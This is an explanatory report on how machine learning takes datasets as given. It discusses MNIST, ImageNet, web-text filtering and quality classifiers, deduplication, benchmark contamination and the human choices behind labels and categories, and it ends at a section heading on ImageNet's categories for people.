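# Data as fact: how machine learning takes its datasets as given, and what is lost

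## What it means to take a dataset as given

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs learn a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. The examples come in datasets, fixed collections that researchers gather, label and often publish for others to use. When a paper reports that a new program is good at something, it usually gives the program's score on a particular dataset. The paper tests the program but takes the dataset as given, much as a student solving for the third side of a triangle takes the lengths of the other two as given.

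But people made those datasets, and they decided which examples to collect and which to throw out, what categories to use, whom to ask for the answers, and what to do when those people disagreed. Any of these decisions can change a program's score. Researchers dispute how much this matters. Critics say that researchers in the field mistake their own constructions for facts about the world. Defenders reply that nobody could compare two programs without fixed, shared datasets, and that flaws in a dataset often don't change how it ranks programs.

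### The terms, on one small example

MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun put together in the 1990s. Each example is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, and the task is to identify which digit, from 0 to 9, it shows. Each image has a **label**, which is the answer recorded for it, such as "7". A **model** is a program with adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model's answers match the labels. MNIST has 60,000 images for training, called the **training data**. Another 10,000 form the **test set**, which is kept out of training because a model could do well on images it was trained on just by memorising them.

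The usual score is **accuracy**, the fraction of test images on which the model's answer equals the label. For a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a model $M$,

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The labels that do the marking go by the name of **ground truth**, a term that, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, has been in use since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant a measurement at ground level.

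A **benchmark** is a shared test set with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, and then rank the resulting models by their scores on the test set, according to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

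The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which means they disagree with the labels on about thirteen of the 10,000 test images. If someone labelled a seven as "1", a model that answers "7" is scored as wrong.

### Data, facts and evidence

The historian Daniel Rosenberg traced the history of the word "data" in a chapter of *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), edited by Lisa Gitelman. The word is the plural of the Latin *datum*, "something given", and a datum is what the parties to an argument grant at the outset. A fact, from the Latin for doing, is what happened or is the case. Evidence, from the Latin for seeing, is whatever lets someone see that a thing is so. One statement can be all three, but if somebody disproves it, it stops being a fact and can still be data. As Rosenberg puts it, "False data is data nonetheless." The seven labeled "1", for example, has a false label,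 but the label is still part of the data, and the model is still marked wrong for answering "7".

The oldest technical use is Euclid's. In the fourth century BCE he gave the name *dedomena*, which became *data* in Latin, to the points, lines and angles supplied in a geometry problem, as opposed to the *quaesita* that the solver has to find. Theologians later used the word for truths of scripture, which they held to be beyond question. In the earliest English example in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1646, a writer uses "heap of data" for a list of theological propositions that he accepts for the sake of argument. *Data as Word* (Rosenberg, 2018) quotes the experimentalist Temple Henry Croker, who wrote in 1761: "Till Experimental Philosophy was introduced, All Science was founded upon Data." Croker meant this as an insult to the older science, because by "data" he meant unchecked assumptions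 rather than facts established by experiment.

Within a few decades, the meaning of "data" had almost reversed. Benjamin Franklin used the word in its modern sense, though ironically, in 1775. He listed what Britain had spent on its American campaign (three million pounds), how many "Yankies" it had killed (150) and how many children had been born in America meanwhile (60,000), and suggested that a mathematical friend could work out from "these data" the time and money needed to kill everyone there.

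To measure the change, Rosenberg searched a database of eighteenth-century books and checked the hits by hand, because most were Latin and some were scanning errors. About 2,300 valid English uses remained. The share concerning mathematics or theology fell from roughly 70% early in the century to about 20% by its end, as medicine, finance, natural history and geography became the main subjects. By then writers mostly used "data" to mean the results of an investigation, whereas earlier writers had used it to mean the starting points. The scanning software also missed many uses, so the totals are too low, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

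On Rosenberg's reading, "data" kept its core sense of something given, but people changed their minds about what deserved to be granted, and observations replaced axioms. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1778 still defined data as quantities one takes for granted "for the sake of the present calculation", with no immediate proof. The modern word refers to the results of observing the world and still implies that we may argue from them without proof, two meanings Croker would have insisted on keeping apart.

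### A benchmark result as an argument

A benchmark paper relies on the same permission. Take a paper that reports a new model M, on a dataset D that someone else made, for some task T. Written out, its argument runs:

- (1) The labels in D are correct.
- (2) D represents task T.
- (3) M matches the labels on a fraction *a* of D.
- Therefore M performs T with accuracy *a*.

Authors seldom spell this argument out. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, observed that research on language processing typically leaves implicit why a better score is progress, and progress towards what. He distinguishes two ways of checking a dataset, which correspond to premises (1) and (2). *Verifying* a dataset means checking that each recorded answer is right, given what the task asks, and *validating* it means arguing that the examples represent the task as a whole. A set of giraffe photographs with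 accurate captions would pass verification. It might be a good test of describing giraffes, but it would be a poor test of describing images in general.

MNIST shows how much premise (2) can hide. Its task is described as recognising handwritten digits, without specifying whose handwriting. Some of the digits came from about two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the rest from five hundred American high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups and scaled and centred every digit. People in France cross their sevens, so anyone who wants to read postcodes on French envelopes needs further reason to expect the same accuracy. For language models, *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues more generally that a high score means little without reason to believe that the benchmark predicts performance on related real tasks, and that such reason is rare.

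The experiment in the paper bears only on (3). It consists of training M, running it on the test images and counting the matches. If someone had replaced 200 of the 10,000 test labels with wrong ones before the file was downloaded, the same code would still produce a score, probably a lower one, and nothing in the procedure would show whether the lower score came from a worse model or from wrong labels. If one person had written every digit, the matches could still be counted in the same way, and the score might well be higher.

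Error bars do not close this gap, although they look as if they might. For a model that scores 99.5% on 10,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.005}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0007,$$

or 0.07 percentage points, so a careful author could report 99.5% give or take 0.14. That margin allows for luck in which images landed in the test set. Even this modest step has conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka list: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Meet all three and the score estimates how the model would do on more images *of the same kind with labels of the same kind*. Any larger conclusion needs more assumptions. They write the pattern as

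$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measurements on a set of models $F$, $A$ for the added assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. The further $I$ reaches beyond the dataset, the more $A$ has to contain, and the more evidence it needs.

In *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan say that "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" is not a scientific claim that could be true or false. The accuracy depends so heavily on where the images came from that nobody can check the sentence unless it names a dataset.

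Premises (1) and (2) can be tested, but that takes a different kind of study from one that reports a model's score. A paper reporting a score usually doesn't test them and relies on whatever the dataset's makers did or failed to do. Schlangen recounts a test of (2) in visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it. After the first large dataset for this task appeared in 2015, researchers found that models without access to the photographs could perform competitively by exploiting regularities in the language. That is evidence against (2), since a test of answering questions about pictures should require the pictures. Another group built a less biased version in 2017. Dataset makers also have standard methods for controlling the quality of labels before release.

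### Accepting a premise and believing it

Arguing from untested premises is often sensible. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguished *accepting* a proposition in a context from *believing* it. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition for one purpose but not for another, without believing it or pretending to. A family budgeting for a trip may accept that fuel will cost the most it has cost all year without believing it, and give a different answer if a neighbour asks what fuel will cost next month.

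Rosenberg uses "given" to mean accepted in this sense. *Culture, Theory, Data*, an introduction to a special issue of *New Literary History*, combines his account with a point it credits to Gitelman and her co-author Virginia Jackson, that people collect and construct every number in a table. These numbers become data when someone provisionally accepts them for a particular argument.

Researchers have good reasons to accept datasets this way. A researcher who tests a method on a well-known public dataset cannot have made up the data to suit the method, and is less likely to be suspected of searching for a dataset that favours it, as *Datasets* points out. Comparing two models also requires less accurate data than measuring how well one performs. If M scores 99.5% and a rival 99.0% on the same test set, we can conclude that M is better at reading digits even if some labels are wrong, as long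 as the dataset's flaws don't favour M by enough to account for the gap. A wrong label that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison.

**Data as fact** means moving from accepting (1) and (2) to believing them. Researchers accept them so that they can compare models. Then, with no new evidence, they assert or act on things that hold only if (1) and (2) are true. The difference shows when the results are used for something other than comparing models. A researcher who has come to believe MNIST's labels in this way will tell a bank that M misreads one digit in two hundred, without checking further. One who merely accepts the labels will say that M beat its rival on MNIST, but will want to look at the labels and at some real cheques before telling the bank M's error rate.

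This report examines the thesis that researchers often make this slide and that it does damage, meaning that a substantial share of the resulting conclusions would change if somebody checked the dataset. The first claim is wrong if benchmark papers mostly confine themselves to comparisons or support their wider claims with separate checks. The second is wrong if the conclusions still hold after the labels are corrected or the dataset is rebuilt. Defenders of the practice already have a strong case on rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka find substantial evidence that the order in which the image benchmark ImageNet ranks models holds up on other image datasets, although the absolute scores drop sharply.

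Researchers who take datasets as given do not seem to be simply credulous. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP) and asked them to predict the results. Respondents greatly overestimated their community's belief in the usefulness of benchmarks. In the interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), many NLP researchers called benchmarks necessary, and nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper is to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table."

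This evidence is indirect, since an opinion about whether benchmarks are useful is not an opinion about whether a particular benchmark's labels are correct. But it suggests looking for the slide in what papers assert and what readers then do, more than in researchers' private opinions. Most people in a field could doubt (1) and (2) and still publish as if both were true, particularly if each of them thought the others had no doubts.

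Some papers avoid the slide by claiming very little. Kiri Wagstaff's *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes Jaime Carbonell, who edited the journal *Machine Learning*, as saying that researchers used the standard datasets of 1992 to determine accuracy "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Such a paper stops at (3). It makes no claim about T that could be false, so the reader learns nothing about T.

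### How the slide happens

The title of *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron* comes from a remark by Geoffrey Bowker, a scholar of information systems. The idea is that data are always already "cooked", because somebody had to decide what would count as a datum before collecting any. In their introduction to the book, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson doubt that anyone would disagree. They compare "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", a phrase whose contradiction is obvious but makes no practical difference. If they are right, reminding researchers that people make datasets will not do much by itself, because researchers already know this.

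On their account, the trouble starts because data come first in an inquiry. People who habitually start from data easily assume, without noticing, that data are transparent and that information needs no explanation. Wanting more data can then turn into believing that data are neutral. Ordinary speech reinforces these assumptions. People say that they collect, enter, store, process, mine and finally interpret data, as though interpretation happened only at the end, when it is part of every earlier step.

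Classification hides the decisions further, because sorting things into categories tends to cover up whatever was ambiguous or disputed about them, and people stop noticing a scheme that works well. Gitelman and Jackson also note that because data are taken as given, a model built on them can seem self-sufficient. Other data would have led to other conclusions, but nothing in the model shows this. Gitelman and Jackson argue from language and historical examples, and they don't estimate how often data come to be taken as given. But their account closely fits the benchmark argument, which starts from (1) and (2) and puts all its visible work into (3).

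Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, use the term naturalization for the way machine learning comes to take datasets as given. Datasets work as infrastructure, and people stop noticing infrastructure that works. Once a dataset is established enough to support research smoothly, its users lose track of the circumstances in which it was built, or take them for granted, and become more likely to treat it as a neutral scientific object. The paper proposes a research programme, so its evidence is thin, mainly that textbooks contain little about data and that papers introducing datasets give too little detail about the decisions behind them.

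MNIST is a literal example of a dataset taken as given. Its makers derived it from older scans at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the exact procedure was lost. The original test set was as large as the training set, but researchers settled on a subset of 10,000 digits, and the other 50,000 were lost too. In 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the procedure by matching images between the two collections, and identified the missing digits. By then, researchers had been publishing scores on the 10,000 digits for some twenty years, which didn't require knowing how the images had got there.

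## How collection and filtering decide what a dataset contains

MNIST's makers started from scans that a government agency already held. Most later datasets start from the web, which holds far more than anyone can use, so someone has to decide what to collect and what to discard before any labeling. Those decisions affect whether the dataset represents its task, which is premise (2) of the benchmark argument. They also change what a model learns, so they can change its score even when its design stays the same.

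### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is probably the most influential benchmark in computer vision. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) traces how Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, built it with her students over two and a half years, finishing the first version in 2009.

Li took the list of things to search for from WordNet, a database of English words from the 1980s that arranges nouns in a tree, so that "chair" sits under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Her team searched for the nouns on several search engines, collected the results with scripts, and took more pictures from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. A search for "cat" returns some pictures without cats, so Li hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture showed the right thing. The first version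 had 14 million images in about 20,000 categories, from red foxes to spatulas.

Because Li started from WordNet, ImageNet got a separate category wherever English has a separate noun, such as "Pembroke corgi". It also got WordNet's words for kinds of people, some of which are slurs. Li could instead have started from the objects people meet in a kitchen or on a street and sent photographers to find them, but each picture would have cost far more.

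The choice of search engines is harder to correct afterwards, because the workers who check the images can reject a dog under "cat" but can't add cats that the search engine didn't return. If a search for "professor" returns mostly white men, all of those pictures can pass the check, and the category will still be mostly white men.

Hanna and colleagues argue that skews of this kind got into ImageNet. They draw on Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies, who found that search engines over-represented white men in positions of power and returned racist and sexualised images of Black, Latina and Asian women. Hanna and colleagues don't count the images in ImageNet, so their argument is better evidence for the direction of the skew than for its size. Images of objects are presumably skewed too, because people tend to post pictures in which the object is easy to see. A spatula half-hidden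 in a drawer had little chance of being included.

In 2010 Li's team launched a competition, with one set of images for training and another for testing. When both sets come from the same kinds of queries and sites, they have the same gaps, so the gaps don't show up in the test score. The alternative is to collect the test images separately. As Högberg and colleagues note, Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that changing how images are sampled for ImageNet can greatly change accuracy, even when the source is the same.

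### Web text and the rules that clean it

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses an enormous amount of unlabelled text, so making the dataset consists almost entirely of collecting and filtering.

Most public datasets of this kind begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. But OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents a dataset made only of public-domain and openly licensed text.

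A web page's code mixes the article with menus and adverts, so a program has to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies text that has already been extracted. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared this text with the output of two other extraction programs by training the same model, with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, on each version. They tested the resulting models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, and those trained on the other two versions scored 24.1 and 24.5.

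The next step filters pages by language. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the dataset's makers set a cutoff. Google researchers required 99% for C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which they built from a single snapshot of April 2019. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports a cutoff of 65% for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. The two teams used different classifiers, so the cutoffs aren't strictly comparable, but a page that mixes English and Spanish could plausibly pass one and fail the other. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering for English removed about half of all documents.

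C4's makers filtered its text with hand-written rules. They dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. Penedo and colleagues tested these rules one at a time. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of all tokens. It also raised scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending for a short description, more than any other single rule. Penedo and colleagues decided that it removed too much text, and wrote a milder rule that removes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10% of tokens. Lines of verse and lists of ingredients seldom end in full stops, so the stricter rule probably removes a lot of both.

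C4's makers also removed any page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions of C4 with and without this filter and compared them.

The word list removed 8% of C4's documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. This makes sense because one listed word is enough to remove a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

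Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than words for other identities. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

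They also estimated each page's dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages the model labeled African American English and 32% of those it labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same dialect model on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to read some of the pages it had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so a good part of the 42% was probably not in the dialect at all. However,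 Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool to count 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them were rarer after filtering with the word list. The filter therefore does seem to remove the dialect disproportionately, even if the 42% figure is wrong.

An alternative was to block websites instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes filtering adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses that schools normally use to control internet access, and FineWeb was also filtered by address. Filtering this way keeps a medical page that mentions sex, but it misses any adult site that the list's compilers haven't found. Although C4 is an old dataset, Penedo and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was still often part of the training mix for newer models.

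### Scoring a page by its likeness to other text

Rules catch broken pages but miss the many dull or worthless pages that are punctuated correctly. To rank what remains, many dataset makers use a **quality classifier**. They choose reference text that they consider good and train a classifier to tell it apart from a random sample of the crawl. They then run the classifier on every page in the crawl. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference text, and they keep the pages with the highest scores. They never have to define quality, because their choice of reference text stands in for a definition.

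Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write out what such a score measures. If the classifier is as good as it can be, and saw equal amounts of both kinds of text, a page $x$ gets the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of meeting that page in the reference text and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ the probability of meeting it in the crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 1% of the reference text and also 1% of the crawl. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference text and 0.01% of the crawl, and scores 0.91. The second kind ranks far higher although it is ten times rarer in the reference text. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike the ordinary web as much as it means that the page is like the reference.

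Dataset makers have used very different standards:

| Dataset | What counts as good text | Which pages stay |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019 crawl) | no reference text, only rules | those that pass every rule |
| GPT-3's web data (2020) | Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | a random draw that favours high scores |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | scores from 0 to 5 for educational value, which the language model Llama 3 gave to 460,000 pages | those with a predicted score of 3 or more |
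| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with machine-written answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | the top 10% |

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the data filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from the company's published description. They tested it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suited the test because the researchers could link each one to census data about its neighbourhood.

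Among opinion pieces, subject affected the score most. An article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" subtracted 5.

Newspapers from richer, better educated and more urban places also scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, added one point to a school's average. But the effects add up, so by the regression's coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points above one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. All the social variables together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

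The same researchers compared the filter's scores with other judgments of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets got statistically indistinguishable scores. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores, which depended far more on the exam question. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored below fan fiction. These results show that "high quality" here meant something much narrower than the phrase suggests. They don't prove that the filter was bad for its purpose, since nobody had shown that prize-winning plays make good training data.

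### What newer filters reward

Newer filters have replaced GPT-3's. In the *DataComp-LM* experiments, Li and colleagues compared the reference text behind GPT-3's filter with alternatives, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the data selected with each. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 37.5 with a GPT-3-style mixture as the reference text, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone, and 41.0 with OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" combined. They also found that human judgements of a page's quality were of limited use in picking good training data.

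That last result is a fair reply to critics like Gururangan and colleagues. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to compare their options for FineWeb, and Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments for DCLM, rather than simply assuming that their filters worked. Training the same model on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its score from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn largely from academic exams.

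But these experiments judge the training data by other datasets, which they take as given. A page counts as good if pages like it raise scores on ARC, MMLU and similar tests, so anything the tests don't cover can disappear from the training data without lowering the scores. Penedo and colleagues found that their educational classifier favoured pages on education and history and cut back those on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the unfiltered version was better at predicting text from Twitter, Reddit and the web at large, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic text.

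Nait Saada and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the gains, that filtering makes the training data resemble the reference text. They trained small models on increasingly strict selections, then measured the models' accuracy on ARC's easier questions and how well they predicted the reference text. Accuracy generally rose as the selection tightened, but prediction of the reference text improved at first and then got worse for every reference except the ARC questions themselves. With two of the references, it ended up worse than with no filtering. Their formula accounts for the decline, because the top-scoring pages resemble only the part of the reference text that is least like the web. They conclude that filtering works mostly by removing bad pages, and that the scores are best understood as a way of aligning the data with the tests.

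Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's respond to content or to style. They took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and instructed a language model to rewrite each one in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two Nvidia classifiers rose by slightly more. About 6 or 7% of the pages failed FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 before rewriting but passed it afterward. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

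The study can't fully rule out that a clearly organised page really is more educational than a messy one with the same facts, in which case the higher score isn't a mistake. Its second experiment gives limited evidence that Llama's scores were too high. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions that Llama had received, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's on the scale of 0 to 5. The pages came from among those whose scores had changed most on rewriting, so the gap may well be smaller for ordinary pages. Penedo and colleagues had reported that their classifier scored 82% on a standard accuracy measure while "treating Llama 3 annotations as ground-truth". If Llama's scores were too high, a classifier that copies them faithfully will score pages too high as well, and the 82% won't reflect this error because it measures only agreement with Llama.

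Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages that the dialect model had assigned, with at least 80% probability, to either African American or White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, although critics complain about that source most. The dialect model's weakness matters here too, because the native speakers had rejected most of the C4 pages in this probability range. Most filters scored genuine transcripts of African American speech above rap lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

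Two other papers report more basic problems with quality classifiers. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, reports that two of three classifiers had high accuracy on a sample of web pages but identified none of the good ones. This can happen when most pages are bad, because a classifier that labels every page bad will be right most of the time. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a classifier trained in the same way as DCLM's and suggests that it may have learned to give news articles lower scores, because its reference text consists of questions and answers. The paper itself uses the word "may" and proposes a competing filter, so its claim is more a hypothesis worth testing than an established flaw.

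### Duplicates and the test set

The web contains many copies of the same text, and dataset makers usually remove them. They first have to decide what a copy is. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. If two pages matched on all eight fingerprints in any group, they counted as duplicates. For two pages that share a fraction $s$ of their five-word runs, the chance of this is

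$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

The chance that two pages are flagged as duplicates is about 21% if they are 60% alike, about 77% if they are 75% alike, and nearly 100% if they are 90% alike. Changing the number of groups or fingerprints would change these probabilities.

They also had to decide where to look for copies. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots but, to their surprise, barely improved the trained model. So they trained two more models on text from a single 2013 snapshot. One used the tenth that had survived, and the other used the discarded nine-tenths, after duplicates within it were removed. The discarded text gave the better model. The surviving text had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that decent pages stay online for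 years and so turn up again in later snapshots, while junk often appears only once. They then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results.

Copies cause a different problem when the copied text belongs to a benchmark. The makers of MNIST separated the training images from the test images, but language models are trained on text from the web, which may include the test questions. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with the test sets of well-known language benchmarks. They found between 2% and 25% of the correct answers for tasks such as summarisation, where the model has to produce a text. For one benchmark built from Wikipedia, more than half of the test sentences were in C4, though without the answers.

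It is less clear how much such overlap inflates scores. Li and colleagues removed passages from their data that matched questions in MMLU and HellaSwag, then retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag. This is good evidence that matching passages didn't produce DCLM's results on those two tests. However, they searched for the question text together with an answer option, so they would have missed paraphrases.

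### Measurements from instruments

Högberg and colleagues collect several cases in which data from cameras and scanners also depends on people's decisions, similar to those about what counts as good writing.

In 2022 Daubar and colleagues catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars. They counted a crater as fresh if they could put limits on when it formed, which required one image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. A crater that formed last year in a place with no earlier image would fail this test, even if its edges were sharp. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of dated impacts, but a model trained on the same labels is given only the picture. It may have to call one of two identical-looking craters fresh and the other not, because of where spacecraft cameras happened to point earlier. The researchers could instead have judged freshness by appearance, which would have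 given a different set of craters and no dates.

MNIST's digits were originally 128 pixels on each side. Its makers shrank them to 28 in the 1990s because computers had little memory, which cut each image from 16,384 pixels to 784. Models trained on MNIST therefore can't use the original scans, or modern ones, until someone shrinks them to match. MNIST scores can't measure how much better a model would do with the discarded detail.

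Hidden processing of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) data has made results look too good. An MRI scanner records raw signals, from which software computes a picture. Researchers who want faster scans train models to produce the picture from fewer signals, and a public database of finished pictures is a convenient source of examples. They can compute the signals that would have produced each picture, delete some, and train the model to restore the picture from the rest. But the pictures may already have been smoothed or compressed without documentation, which leaves less detail to restore. The test pictures come from the same database, so they are also easier to restore.

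In a 2022 study, Shimron and colleagues called this "off-label" use of data, by analogy with prescribing a drug for a condition it wasn't approved for. Högberg and colleagues report from that study that performance fell by 47% when a model trained on processed data was applied to newly collected scans. They don't say which performance measure they mean, so the figure is hard to translate into missed diagnoses or blurred images. The alternative was to train and test on the scanner's raw signals, but these take more storage and fewer hospitals share them.

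## How categories and labels are made

After collecting and filtering their examples, a dataset's makers still need answers to score a model against. Florian Jaton spent 30 months embedded with AI teams. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he argues that these answers reflect the people who produced them.

The example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding what follows from a text. An annotator reads two sentences and assumes that the first is true. The annotator then labels the pair "entailment" if the second must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. Here, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, which are advertising supplements printed in advance. The second is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

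In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave this pair to four annotators, who between them chose all three labels. Two chose neutral, because the text mentions only how low the price may be. One chose contradiction, because the text says 5 or 6 cents. The fourth chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." Datasets usually keep only the most common answer, so this pair would be labelled "neutral" and a model that answered "contradiction" would be marked wrong.

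### The choice of categories

With only two categories, "follows" and "doesn't follow", three of the four annotators would have agreed. Merging categories can also raise a model's score a good deal.

Barrett, Balme and colleagues trained a neural network to map the landing site of a European Mars rover from orbital images (*NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, 2020). They labelled about 1,500 small images by hand, each covering a square 128 metres across, using 14 types of terrain. The model scored 74% on the 14 types, and 92% when they merged similar types into five groups, such as bedrock and large ripples.

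Högberg and colleagues call these figures accuracies and write that a newly trained classifier achieved the second. But Barrett and colleagues report both for the final run of one model, and the measure is mean intersection over union. For each type of terrain, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the labels assign to that type by the number that at least one of them does. The final figure is the average over all types.

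Merging categories can raise the score even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose 100 pixels show smooth bedrock and 100 show rough bedrock, and the model mistakes 20 of each for the other. For smooth bedrock, 80 pixels are smooth in both the labels and the predictions, and 120 are smooth in at least one of them, so the score is 80/120, or 67%. Rough bedrock also gets 67%. If we merge the two into "bedrock", the score rises to 100%.

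The two Mars scores suit different purposes. Barrett and colleagues found that the model mostly confused types within the same group, and that many of these types shade into one another, so nobody could separate them with complete reliability. Someone steering a rover around large ripples loses little with five groups, but a geologist studying the texture of the bedrock loses the distinction that matters. The score also depends on what counts as a match. In a separate check of sample locations, the model was right about 53% of the time when judged by the pixel and 72% when judged by the surrounding landscape. With merged groups, it was right about 88% of the time.

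When a dataset's makers merge two categories, the original labels sometimes can't be recovered. Högberg and colleagues describe a popular mushroom dataset whose labels come from an Audubon Society field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in the "poisonous" category. This is sensible for deciding which mushrooms to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which ones were moved. A model that matches every label has therefore learned which mushrooms to avoid, and nobody can tell from the dataset how well it recognises poisonous ones. Högberg and colleagues point out that we don't know how many papers would have reached different conclusions with the original three categories.

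### ImageNet's categories for people

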